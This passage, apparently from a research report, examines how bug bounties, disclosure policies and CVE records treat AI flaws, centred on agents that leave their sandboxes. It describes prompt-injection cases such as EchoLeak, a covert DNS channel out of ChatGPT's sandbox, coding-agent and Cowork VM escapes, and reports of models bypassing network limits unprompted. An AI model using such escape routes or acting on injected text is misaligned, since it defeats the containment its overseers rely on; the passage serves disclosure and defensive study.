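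Reference lists also miss what people learn from one another in person. Babcock and colleagues thanked Victoria Krakovna for feedback on the 2017 guidelines, and she later compiled a widely used list of reward-hacking examples. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the CaMeL paper and spoke at two of the 2026 security meetings. Schroeder de Witt cites a 2026 paper on multi-agent security that he wrote with a large group, including J. Sotiropoulos, K. Katz and R. F. D. Rosario. These three are almost certainly the people who launched OWASP's list of agent risks. If so, those practitioners had an academic co-author working on Lampson's problem, even if neither side cites the other for it.

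## What bug bounties and disclosure policies accept

When Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, hardly any AI company had said publicly whether it wanted such reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found only five that had mentioned AI by the end of 2022. One of these, Tripadvisor's, mentioned the company's AI systems only to exclude them. Many more policies cover AI now, but they mostly treat a flaw as something an outsider exploits, which makes it hard to report an agent that leaves its sandbox unprompted.

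### How the study worked

The three researchers, all at the University of Edinburgh, took the companies from nine AI categories in the product lists of the market-research firm Gartner. The categories range from model providers to data-science platforms and exclude companies that only put a chatbot on their website. For each company, the researchers checked the security.txt files where websites publish reporting instructions, the main bounty platforms, and ordinary search results.

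Of the 264 companies checked, 168 had a public disclosure policy or contact details. The other 96, or 36%, had no public way to report a flaw, not even an email address. About 40% of all the companies ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% only listed a contact.

Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by what it did, such as excluding a type of flaw or setting a separate price. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and the measure discounts agreement by chance. The researchers also compared archived versions of the policies and found 205 changes concerning AI between 2018 and 2025.

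### What the percentages count

Piao and colleagues report that 71% of the policies that mention prompt injection put it in scope, compared with 45% of those that mention harmful output and 27% of those that mention jailbreaking (getting a model to do what its safety training forbids). Each percentage is based on a small number of policies.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
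|---|---|---|---|
| Data access, authorisation and authentication | 19 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| System integrity | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented answers) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but its results section gives 14%, which is the correct figure for one out of seven. That rate would double if one more vendor changed its policy. Assuming no policy is counted twice, the ten that accept prompt injection are 21% of the vendors that mention AI and less than 4% of the whole sample.

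Vendors readily accept reports that show someone reached data or functions they should not have, whatever part AI played. They are less willing to accept a report the more it concerns what the model wrote.

None of the study's 17 named types covers an agent that exceeds its limits on its own initiative. System integrity comes closest, and one policy explicitly accepts flaws that "potentially break out of sandboxed interpreters". That wording covers a flaw in the sandbox but not an agent's tendency to look for such flaws.

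### Three kinds of vendor

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. The *proactive* vendors, 46 of the 264, tell researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explain what they want and often provide examples or test guides. Another 29 add AI products or flaw types to an ordinary policy with little explanation. The remaining eight, including OpenAI at the time, excluded AI issues from their bounties but offered another way to report them.

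The 115 *silent* vendors have policies that do not mention AI, but this does not always mean they refuse reports of AI flaws. Cursor, a silent vendor that makes a coding agent, had repaired a flaw that let a prompt injection run code. Another 49 use bounty platforms that have added AI categories to their forms, so a researcher can submit an AI flaw without knowing whether the vendor will accept it.

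Of the 103 *restrictive* vendors, seven explicitly refuse AI reports. The other 96 have no reporting channel at all, which may reflect youth or neglect more than any view about AI. The totals are also slightly inconsistent, since the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse add up to 53 companies that address AI, five more than the 48 the researchers counted earlier.

Policies that mention AI tend to offer researchers better terms overall. Of these policies, 67% promise some protection from legal action, compared with 18% of the others, and 65% commit to a response time, compared with 31%. Companies with more developed security programmes were probably the first to mention AI in their policies, so adding it may account for little of the difference.

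Of 33 bug bounties that published their payments for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most serious conventional flaws.

### Policies compared with incidents and papers

To check whether the policies matched reported incidents, the researchers filtered 1,130 entries from the AI Incident Database, up to December 2024, to about 320 that involved vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these and misinformation 15%, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. Another 25% fell under system failures and limitations, a category broad enough to include misbehaving agents as well as ordinary malfunctions. The database relies heavily on press coverage, so it probably underrepresents technical flaws that vendors fixed quietly.

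The comparison with research used AI papers from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024. The number of papers is 260 in the abstract but 359 in the methods section. Academics and vendors had similar interests, mostly technical attacks on models. But the sample includes no papers from machine-learning conferences or alignment forums, so it can't show how far vendors' policies lag behind alignment research.

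Vendors lagged behind academic security researchers. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but the first policies to accept reports of such attacks, from Google and Microsoft, came in 2023. Of the policies' mentions of AI, 70% date from 2023 and 2024, compared with about 45% of the incidents and about 45% of the papers.

For prompt injection, the paper reports a much shorter delay, partly because the software company Asana supposedly added the term to its policy in 2020. That date is hard to believe, since the term dates from September 2022. The paper also gives the month as March in one place and June in another, so later wording may have been attributed to an earlier version of the page. The broader claim may still hold without Asana, since seven companies updated their policies on AI in 2023.

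Piao and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have accepted AI flaws under its general terms long before it named them. The dates they report show when vendors told researchers what to expect, which matters most to people outside security. An experienced bounty hunter may know to present an AI flaw as unauthorised access, while an alignment researcher might read a policy that doesn't mention AI flaws and give up on reporting one.

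### The main programmes in late 2026

The largest companies' programmes have changed since the study ended in August 2025, and agents now feature in several of them.

| Programme | What it pays for where agents are concerned | What it excludes | Where excluded reports can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty | Reliable hijacking of an agent by an outsider's text; disallowed actions on OpenAI's website at scale; other agent actions with plausible and material harm | Jailbreaks, and content-policy bypasses without demonstrable harm | Occasional private bounties |
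| OpenAI security bounty | Vulnerabilities in products such as Codex and ChatGPT | Safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities | The safety bounty |
| Anthropic public bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code, including Claude Code | Model content and responses | A separate email address |
| Google AI bounty | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive information | Content problems, including jailbreaks | Reporting tools inside each product |
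| Microsoft Copilot bounty | Flaws with a demonstrated security impact | Injections that affect only the attacker; content problems | An "AI derived harm" option in its reporting portal |

OpenAI has changed its position the most. In the policy that Piao and colleagues studied, it argued that model issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly" and so suited bounties poorly. In March 2026 it opened a public bounty for safety problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). An injection attack on an agent must work at least 50% of the time to be eligible. OpenAI's safety and security teams both sort the reports and can pass them between the safety and security bounties.

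*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that critical flaws in core products now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and exceptional ones up to $100,000, before bonuses. Part of the bonus depends on report quality, and OpenAI values a reliable demonstration because it isolates the bug and shows when someone could exploit it.

Anthropic limits its public bounty to infrastructure and code. In the version of 7 May 2026, it said it was working on a general fix for bypasses of Claude Code's command approval prompt and would probably close new reports of such bypasses as duplicates. If a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking and other software then runs those files, Anthropic considers any consequences the user's responsibility and does not treat them as a vulnerability.

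Anthropic has paid for some findings about model behaviour through separate programmes. One offered up to $15,000 for new "universal" jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a later, invite-only round. Alignment researchers follow these programmes closely, but the threat they address is still a person trying to misuse the model.

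Google's highest base award for AI flaws is $20,000, for severe "rogue actions" in its main products, according to Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*. The term resembles OWASP's "rogue agents", but Google uses it for attacks on a victim's account or data. Google does not think a reward programme is the right format for content problems, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports. Google has also long run a bounty for abuse risks, which are features that can cause unexpected damage, but its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe the danger as malicious use.

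Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer versions of its assistant and pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw that lets an attacker run code. It pays at most $8,000 for "inference manipulation", which Microsoft defines as manipulating a model's response to individual requests without modifying the model. A separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which ran for a month in early 2026, excluded flaws in user-created agents with an insecure design. A business that built its own agent on Microsoft's service would therefore have had to deal with such a flaw itself.

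The most direct bounty for containment came from Vercel, a cloud company that sells a sandbox for running agents' code. In August 2026 it offered up to $50,000 per flaw, from a pool of $1 million, to anyone who could break out of the sandbox or get past its network firewall. It reserved the top reward for access to another customer's data. Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026) links the timing to the escape of OpenAI's models a few weeks earlier. Vercel could test its sandbox this way without knowing what kind of agent might try to escape.

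### An escape with no attacker

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests. The sandbox lets the agent write to one folder and download packages from one registry. The agent can't finish with the permitted packages, so it exploits a weakness in the sandbox, fetches a file from elsewhere on the internet and completes the job. Nothing it read contained hostile instructions. The developer finds the outside connection in a log two days later.

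The developer has learned that the sandbox has a flaw and that the agent exploited it without being asked. If the agent is Claude Code, the flaw falls within the scope of Anthropic's public bug bounty because it is in the company's code. The developer must be the first to report it and must supply reproduction steps and a working demonstration. The easiest way to make the demonstration reliable is to leave out the model and trigger the flaw by hand. An engineer could then fix the sandbox without learning that an agent had found the flaw by itself.

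The agent's conduct is harder to classify. Anthropic excludes "issues related to model content and responses" and gives jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations as examples. An unauthorised network connection is not obviously any of these. The developer could report it to the email address for safety issues, with enough detail for staff to replicate it, but the policy does not offer a reward.

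Other parts of the policy are also written for people who went looking for a flaw. Anthropic presumes good faith if the person was testing its systems for the "sole purpose" of finding vulnerabilities, whereas this developer was trying to repair a program. The company is very unlikely to sue a customer over this, but no clause clearly applies to the customer's case. Anthropic also excludes compromises "involving an insider", which presumably means human staff and not agents.

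A report about the agent's conduct is more likely to be accepted if the agent is an OpenAI product. The injection category does not apply because no outsider's text was involved, nor does the rule about OpenAI's website, because the agent went elsewhere. That leaves the clause for other potentially harmful actions by agents, which requires plausible and material harm but mentions neither an attacker nor a minimum success rate. A report that the agent had read stored passwords would probably qualify, but a report that it had downloaded a harmless file might not, even though the agent crossed the same boundary in both cases.

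| Part of the finding | Anthropic's public bounty | OpenAI's two bounties |
|---|---|---|
| The hole in the sandbox | Fits, if the developer can reproduce it | Probably fits the security bounty |
| The agent's unprompted use of it | No clear category; possibly excluded as a model response | Fits the safety bounty if the harm is plausible and material |
| Attempts that the sandbox blocked | No category | Difficult to fit, because no harm followed |

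The last row could matter a good deal to alignment researchers. In training, about four in five of Mythos Preview's attempts to get around network restrictions failed. For a security team, a blocked attempt is evidence that the sandbox works, but it also shows what the agent would have done in a weaker sandbox.

OpenAI also has a separate contact for reporting security incidents, which the developer could reasonably use if the agent had damaged something. The developer would then have three OpenAI channels to choose from for one event, a problem Longpre and colleagues complain about. They found that AI companies often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report and that some of OpenAI's options overlap.

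### The vendors' case for narrow scopes

The most common reason for exclusion in the Edinburgh study was lack of demonstrable impact, which eight vendors gave. Seven said the behaviour was expected of a language model, five said researchers could not reproduce it consistently, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they could not patch it. Google added that a jailbreak affects only the session of the person who performs it and that preventing all jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible".

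Reproducibility is a serious problem for rare behaviour. Suppose that an agent leaves its sandbox in 0.01% of runs, about as often as Mythos Preview's bypasses succeeded in training. To have a 95% chance of seeing this even once, a researcher would need

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0001)} \approx 30{,}000 \text{ runs.}$$

The vendor's staff would need about as many to check the claim. Few outsiders could afford that, and a company that paid without checking would encourage people to make up reports.

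The other practical worry is the volume of reports. Anyone can make a model give a wrong answer by asking enough questions, so a reward for each error would pay people to keep asking. A triage team busy with odd chatbot answers may be slow to notice a flaw that exposes customers' data. Anthropic already closes theoretical reports written by AI and requires a working demonstration. It kept its 2025 model-safety bounty invite-only, citing the need for timely feedback.

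These arguments are stronger for content than for agents' actions. An agent that leaves its sandbox crosses a defined boundary and usually leaves a log. Developers can patch the flaw in the sandbox as they would any other bug, even if they can't patch the agent's tendency to escape. OpenAI's 50% rule also shows that a vendor can set a standard for behaviour that varies from run to run, although that threshold would exclude nearly everything that worries alignment researchers. For rare events, the vendor could accept one well-documented transcript and search its own records for similar cases, which an outsider can't do.

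A vendor can also accept a report without paying for it. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track content problems through channels separate from their bounties, with data that outside researchers could study. They do not argue that bounties should cover these problems. Separate channels would answer most of the objections about cost, though someone would still have to read the reports.

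### A single form for every kind of flaw

Longpre and a larger group argued for a broader system in 2025 in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Piao and colleagues cite its calls for standard reports, legal protection for researchers, and a way to relay findings along the supply chain. Relaying findings is especially relevant to agents because one company may make the agent, another the model and a third the sandbox, and a customer may not know which one to tell about an escape. Microsoft, for instance, asks researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI.

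FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, is an attempt to build such a system. It accepts reports of any flaw, which it defines as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition requires neither an attacker nor prior harm. Covering implicit policies is useful because a developer may never have written down that an agent must not look for holes in its sandbox.

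The finder completes the form in eight steps. Answers to early questions about the type of problem determine which fields appear later. The form has 17 to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. The system then produces a standard, machine-readable report, which the finder can download or send to several developers, coordination centres and incident databases at once.

The form's design is a compromise between people who file reports, who wanted it short, and people who receive them, who wanted detail because the same model may behave differently depending on its version, its settings and the product it is used through. Most existing forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. For an agent escape, the missing details would probably include the agent's tools and permissions.

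With FLARE-AI, the developer in the example could describe the sandbox flaw and the agent's conduct in one report and send it to the agent's maker, CERT and the AI Incident Database. Each recipient would still decide how to respond. FLARE-AI does not change a company's bounty terms, so the maker might fix the sandbox, pay a bounty for the flaw and take no action on the agent's conduct.

Adoption is at an early stage. Longpre and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT, MITRE and Hugging Face among their collaborators, say the partners in their routing diagram represent real commitments, and have put a demonstration version online. Commitments to receive reports are a good start, but a count of reports received and acted on would be stronger evidence of adoption. The researchers did not consult Microsoft, and its Copilot terms, revised in October 2026, do not mention the system.

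FLARE-AI also does not publish reports itself. An alignment researcher outside the companies would learn of the escape only if the finder also reported it to a body that does, such as the AI Incident Database.

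## CVE records and researchers' reports on agent sandboxes

Bounty reports usually stay with the vendor, but CVE records and researchers' write-ups are public and dated, so they show what people outside the company could have known about an agent's sandbox, and when. In the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, most of the flaws that vendors fixed in installed software got a CVE number or an advisory, while flaws in hosted services got one less often. When vendors rejected or downgraded a report, they usually said the flaw would be hard for an outside attacker to exploit, which matters less if the agent itself may misbehave.

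### What a CVE record contains

Under the CVE Program's rules, a record must name at least one affected product, describe the flaw in English, give its type or cause, and link to at least one other public page about it. Issuers should take the type from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of kinds of flaws. They may credit the finder in a separate field, but not in the description. A severity score is optional, but many records have one, usually from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. That score runs from 0 to 10 and depends partly on what an attacker needs, such as an existing account or a victim who clicks on something.

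A typical record, dated 25 August 2026, covers a set of Amazon tools for agents. It is reproduced in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page of a European vulnerability database. In versions before 0.8.5, a crafted prompt could bypass the step where a person approves the agent's code. An administrator can act on this within minutes by installing version 0.8.5. An alignment researcher would also want to know whether the agent ever skips the approval step without a crafted prompt, but CVE records have no standard field for that.

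The weakness described in this record is prompt injection, which has had its own entry in the catalogue for some time. The *Common Weakness Enumeration* page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists only 32 vulnerabilities under that entry. The real number is probably much higher, because issuers can file the same problem under older kinds of injection.

A CVE number mainly gives people a common name for a flaw. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security made this point at a forum in July 2026 while arguing that the growing list of CVEs is no reason to panic, according to notes by the CVE Program (2026). Common names also help people trace duplicated work. If two teams describe the same hole in an agent's sandbox without a CVE number, a reader has to compare the technical details to learn that it is the same hole.

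### Why hosted services often get no record

Issuers should assign a CVE number when they have reasonable evidence of a vulnerability in a product within their scope and the flaw is public or soon will be. The rules recommend disclosure more strongly when a flaw could do significant harm or when people outside the supplier need to act. A company that fixes a flaw on its own servers may conclude that nobody else needs to act. If it also intends to keep the flaw private, and nobody else is likely to publish it, the rules forbid the company from assigning a number.

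But the rules do not exclude hosted services, and they include a label for records about products available only as hosted services. In June 2025 the start-up Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an email with hidden instructions make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak its user's data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, but it still published a record, CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3. A year earlier the company had promised to publish records for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act.

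EchoLeak also reached academic readers fairly quickly. In September 2025, Pavan Reddy and Aditya Sanjay Gujral posted a case study of it as a prompt injection attack on a deployed product.

### Why a model's behaviour gets none

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also refers to behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. On a broad reading, that could include an agent's habit of looking for gaps in its sandbox.

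Other guidance makes this reading unlikely to prevail. Under that guidance, issuers should not treat bypassing an inherently imperfect detector as a vulnerability unless the detector barely works or has a specific bug. A filter that catches most injected instructions is probably a detector of this kind. NVIDIA argues that records should generally cover applications and frameworks rather than models. In its view, most CVE requests about models really concern the surrounding software, a tampered supply chain, or statistical behaviour such as memorised data, and such behaviour is not a vulnerability under the CVE definition. A draft playbook from the CVE Program's AI working group, which the CVE Board discussed, also attributes most problems to the applications built on models.

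This is mostly sensible for a numbering system. A record should help an administrator find the affected versions and install a fixed one, and a behaviour that appears in one run in ten thousand may have no fixed version. But models have version names too, and a customer choosing between two of them would benefit from knowing that one tries to leave its sandbox more often. System cards sometimes contain this information, but nobody numbers the behaviours so that a reader can look one up across companies.

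The rules let issuers decide that something people once accepted has become a vulnerability, as happened with old encryption methods when computers became fast enough to break them. A sandbox that was adequate for ordinary scripts could likewise become a vulnerability once agents can search it for holes.

Researchers who study the CVE list also tend to assume an attacker. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorts entries from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI flaws, flaws in the AI supply chain, and adversarial AI. An agent that leaves its sandbox unprompted doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

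AI companies may soon issue more CVE numbers themselves. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial for laboratories whose models find flaws in other suppliers' software. Participants must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding and check for duplicates. The pilot doesn't cover the behaviour of their own models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* mentions Anthropic as a potential numbering authority. A laboratory that became the authority for its own products would also gain the right of first refusal over reports about its own agents.

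### A hidden channel out of ChatGPT's sandbox

ChatGPT can run Python code in a sandbox that OpenAI designed to have no direct internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a way around this limit. The sandbox blocked ordinary connections but still let programs look up internet addresses, and these lookups could carry small amounts of data in both directions, which made them a covert channel in Lampson's sense.

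In one demonstration, the researchers built a customised ChatGPT to act as a doctor and gave it a patient's laboratory results. The patient's name and the model's medical assessment arrived at a server they controlled. An attacker using this method could skip most of a file and ask the model to send only its conclusions, much as Schroeder de Witt's strategic agent would pick out the most damaging fact.

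When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. According to Check Point Research, the model assumed its sandbox could not send data out, so it did not recognise the transfer as one. If that is right, the answer was a mistake rather than a lie. Alignment researchers who question models about their own actions have good reason to read this report, although it came from a security company and concerns an outside attacker.

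OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already found the underlying problem internally, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The public account appeared 38 days later and doesn't mention a CVE number or a bounty. OpenAI could have used its CVE policy, under which it reserves numbers, shares them with the people who reported the flaws, and lists public records on a disclosure page.

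### Seven flaws in coding agents

In July 2026, Pillar Security published a series on the coding agents Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) found that in almost every case the agent wrote a file where it had permission to, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded it, so the agent did not have to break the sandbox.

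The researchers trace the seven flaws to four design mistakes. Some sandboxes blocked only a list of known dangers and missed others. Some tools treated project settings as harmless data when they were instructions to run code. One tool approved commands by name without considering what they would do in context. Others let agents contact a powerful background service running outside the sandbox.

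When the series began on 20 July, vendors had fixed five of the seven flaws. Of those five, one had a CVE number, two were waiting for one, and the other two had an advisory on GitHub. Cohen and colleagues mention a bounty for only one of them, a flaw in Codex rated high severity.

Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid and praised their quality, but downgraded both because it considered the flaws difficult to exploit. In one case it explained that an attacker would first have to trick the user or get the user to trust a repository with hidden instructions. That reasoning is fair for setting a bounty, since most attackers would need that step, but it is a poor guide to the risk of an agent looking for a way round a restriction itself, because the agent is already in the project folder and does not need to trick anyone.

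Cohen and colleagues also write about agents that outsiders have manipulated. But their main advice is to ask what an agent can write and which programs will trust its output, which applies whatever the agent's reasons. An alignment researcher designing a test could use the same list of four mistakes.

### Three reports on Claude Cowork

Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. On a user's computer, it runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that is supposed to keep the agent away from the real one. Three reports concern this virtual machine.

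The first came from Armadin, the start-up where Evan Peña works. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), Armadin reported a chain of flaws in the Windows version of Claude Cowork on 20 March. Anthropic replied four days later that the chain did not qualify because an attacker would already need to be running code on the user's computer. Armadin published its findings on 1 July. Anthropic's reason is fairly convincing under either threat model. Someone who already controls programs on the real machine gains less by taking over the virtual one, and an agent confined to the virtual machine would not already be running code outside it.

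The second report is harder to dismiss. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes a demonstration by Accomplish AI, published on 23 July. The researchers gave Cowork one folder on a Mac and sent it a short message. The agent used a known flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the virtual machine's operating system, to gain full control of the virtual machine. It could then read and write files across the Mac, including stored passwords for cloud services. It needed no foothold outside the sandbox.

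Anthropic closed this report as "informative" and did not issue a direct fix. The next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default, which avoided the problem, but people who ran it locally remained exposed unless they hardened their own settings.

The Linux kernel flaw had a CVE number and a severity score of nearly 8. The CVE number belongs to Linux, and under the CVE rules, products that share vulnerable code share one number. It does not cover Anthropic's decision to give the virtual machine's administrator account access to the Mac's files. Without that access, the flaw would have let the agent take over only the virtual machine. A company that searched the CVE list for Cowork would not learn about this route to the Mac's files from the Linux record.

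The search would turn up Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574*, which covers a different flaw. Some versions of Cowork for Mac did not check whether someone had altered the virtual machine's disk image. To exploit this, an attacker would also need to be running code on the victim's computer, the condition Anthropic had cited when it turned down Armadin. The two flaws may differ in other ways that justify the different outcomes, or different people may have made the decisions.

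In its own writing on containment, Anthropic lists model misbehaviour as a risk alongside outside attackers and reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

### An open route through Vercel's firewall

In October 2026 the start-up AIR reported a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) explains that an approved server could pass data on to an unapproved one, so the sandbox never contacted the forbidden destination directly. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, but could not rule it out. Vercel told AIR it needed time because it did not yet know how to repair the flaw, so AIR published before there was a fix.

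AIR presented this as a danger from "rogue" agents. Its co-founder Niv Hoffman said that companies could have small versions of the Hugging Face intrusion with their own agents. The demonstration was a little more conventional, since the data went to a server that an attacker controlled. An agent acting alone would need to have or find such a server. AIR's wording still suggests that, after the July intrusion, a security company expected its customers to worry about what an agent might do on its own.

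Vercel's August bounty for sandbox escapes, which closed on 1 September, covered flaws of this kind (Vercel, 2026). Hoffman described the flaw as apparently longstanding, so it was probably present during the bounty. Either the participants missed it, or someone reported it and Vercel had not yet found a fix. Vercel promised to publish the techniques that participants discovered, which could show which happened.

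### The cases compared

"Not mentioned" in the table means that the published accounts do not mention a CVE number or a payment, though there may have been one.

| Case | Kind of flaw | Dates | Vendor's response | CVE record | Bounty | First published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Aim Security) | Prompt injection that leaks data | Published June 2025 | Fixed on its servers | Yes | Not mentioned | Finder's blog |
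| ChatGPT sandbox (Check Point) | Covert channel | Fixed 20 February 2026; published 30 March | Had already found it; fixed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Finder's blog |
| Cowork on Windows (Armadin) | Escape and loss of network limits | Reported 20 March 2026; published 1 July | Said it did not qualify | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Finder's own report |
| Four coding agents (Pillar) | Seven flaws, mostly misplaced trust in files | Published from 20 July 2026 | Five fixed, two downgraded | One issued, two pending | One mentioned | Finder's blog |
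| Cowork on Mac (Accomplish AI) | Known kernel flaw plus broad file access | Published 23 July 2026 | Closed as "informative"; default changed | Only for Linux | Not mentioned | Finder's own report |
| Vercel Sandbox (AIR) | Gap in network filter | Published 12 October 2026 | Looking for a fix | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Finder's blog |

Each finder published its own account, and most of what outsiders know comes from those accounts. Someone who relied on the CVE list would have learned of EchoLeak and at least one of Pillar's seven flaws, but probably not the ChatGPT channel. The finders' blogs covered all of them, but a reader would have had to know which small companies to follow.

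### Flaws that several people found

Check Point's report on the ChatGPT channel was a confirmed duplicate, because OpenAI had already found the problem. Guan's report on Claude Code's network filter was probably another. At the CVE Program's forum, Ken Williams of Broadcom described duplicates as a general burden on companies, which find a flaw internally, then receive a report of the same flaw from outside months later and have to process it again.

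Official code-review agents are the most likely place to find more duplicates. These are ready-made workflows that run an agent on a software project, for example to check changes that strangers propose. In December 2025 the security company Aikido warned that text from strangers could hijack such agents, including ones built on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In April 2026 Guan published similar attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. In a Black Hat talk that August, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented successful attacks on official workflows from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Less than two weeks later, Dan Lisichkin of Pillar described how an attack that started with a public message on GitHub had compromised a Google cloud project through Gemini CLI.

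Aikido and Guan clearly found the same general weakness, and Lisichkin's case looks closely related. Meged focused on hidden assumptions in the workflows, so the flaws he found may have been new ones in the same products. Four teams reported flaws in Google's agent within nine months, which is good evidence of duplicated effort but does not prove that any two reported the same bug.

Users did not always hear about the repairs. According to Guan, the vendors paid him bounties but issued no CVE records or public advisories. Not telling users does more harm here than with a hosted service, because many projects pin their workflow to a particular version and keep running the flawed one until someone tells them to change it. The CVE rules recommend a public record in this situation because people other than the supplier have to act.

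Duplicate reports would be useful to researchers if vendors published them. Suppose that one team finds $n_1$ flaws in a sandbox, a second team finds $n_2$, and $m$ of these are the same. If both teams search independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, the first team's share of the second team's flaws should be close to its share of all flaws:

$$\frac{m}{n_2} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

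In a hypothetical example, one team finds 10 flaws in a sandbox and another finds 8, with 2 in common. The estimated total is 40 flaws, of which the teams have found 16 and missed about 24. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Security teams tend to look in the same obvious places first, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Even a low estimate would help someone decide whether a sandbox is safe for a capable agent, but usually only the vendor has the numbers needed to calculate it.

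### A model told to leave a virtual machine

In August 2026 Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits tested whether a virtual machine could hold an agent that was trying to get out. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes how he gave GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, a capture-the-flag task that required it to break out of a virtual machine on his Linux computer and read a file on the computer itself. He told it to keep a log and gave it little help beyond restarting the computer when it froze.

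Dinaburg counts three escapes. In the first, the agent used a flaw that researchers had disclosed a few weeks earlier. He then installed every update available for his version of Linux, and the agent escaped by combining a known flaw that the updates did not fix with another that had no CVE number. Finally, he rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code. The agent worked for about 12 hours, abandoned several approaches, and found a reliable way out using three previously unknown flaws and one that developers had fixed without recognising it as a security problem.

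In the first of these, the attack froze the host computer before the agent gained control, so it was not strictly an escape. Dinaburg had no doubt that the agent would have succeeded with more work, and the later results make that plausible.

The set-up also favoured the agent in some ways. Dinaburg started it outside the virtual machine and gave it remote access to the inside, so that a crash there would not end the test. It may therefore have known more about the host computer than a confined agent would. He used one machine, with an older version of Linux and some hardware protections turned off. The agent tried to exploit the missing protections but could not do so reliably. These limits make it hard to estimate how often such an agent would escape from a well-maintained commercial service. They weaken the main result less, because the final attack worked against freshly built software.

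The second and third escapes also show a practical problem with missing CVE records. Developers had already fixed two of the flaws but had not marked them as security problems. Stability-focused Linux distributions accept few changes other than security fixes, so unmarked fixes can take a long time to reach users. The agent read the developers' changes directly and could tell what they meant without a CVE record.

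Dinaburg concludes that people should treat advanced agents like a patient, well-equipped attacker and stop assuming that a virtual machine will contain them. Babcock and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about superintelligent systems in 2017, and Redwood Research has long told developers to plan for models they cannot trust. Dinaburg reached his conclusion without making any claim about models' goals. He had told the agent to escape, so his test gives no evidence that it would try to escape without being told.

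Vercel's chief technology officer told Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), to break out of Vercel Sandbox. Vercel's *Everything hackable will get hacked* reports that the model failed, although it mapped the system's weak points and built its own virtual machine to test ideas. Both the model and the sandbox differed from Dinaburg's, so nobody can tell which one explains the different outcome. Vercel uses Firecracker, a stripped-down type of virtual machine. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026), which covers Dinaburg's work, reports that Firecracker gave some containment but that vulnerabilities remained.

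### Who finds the flaws and who hears about them

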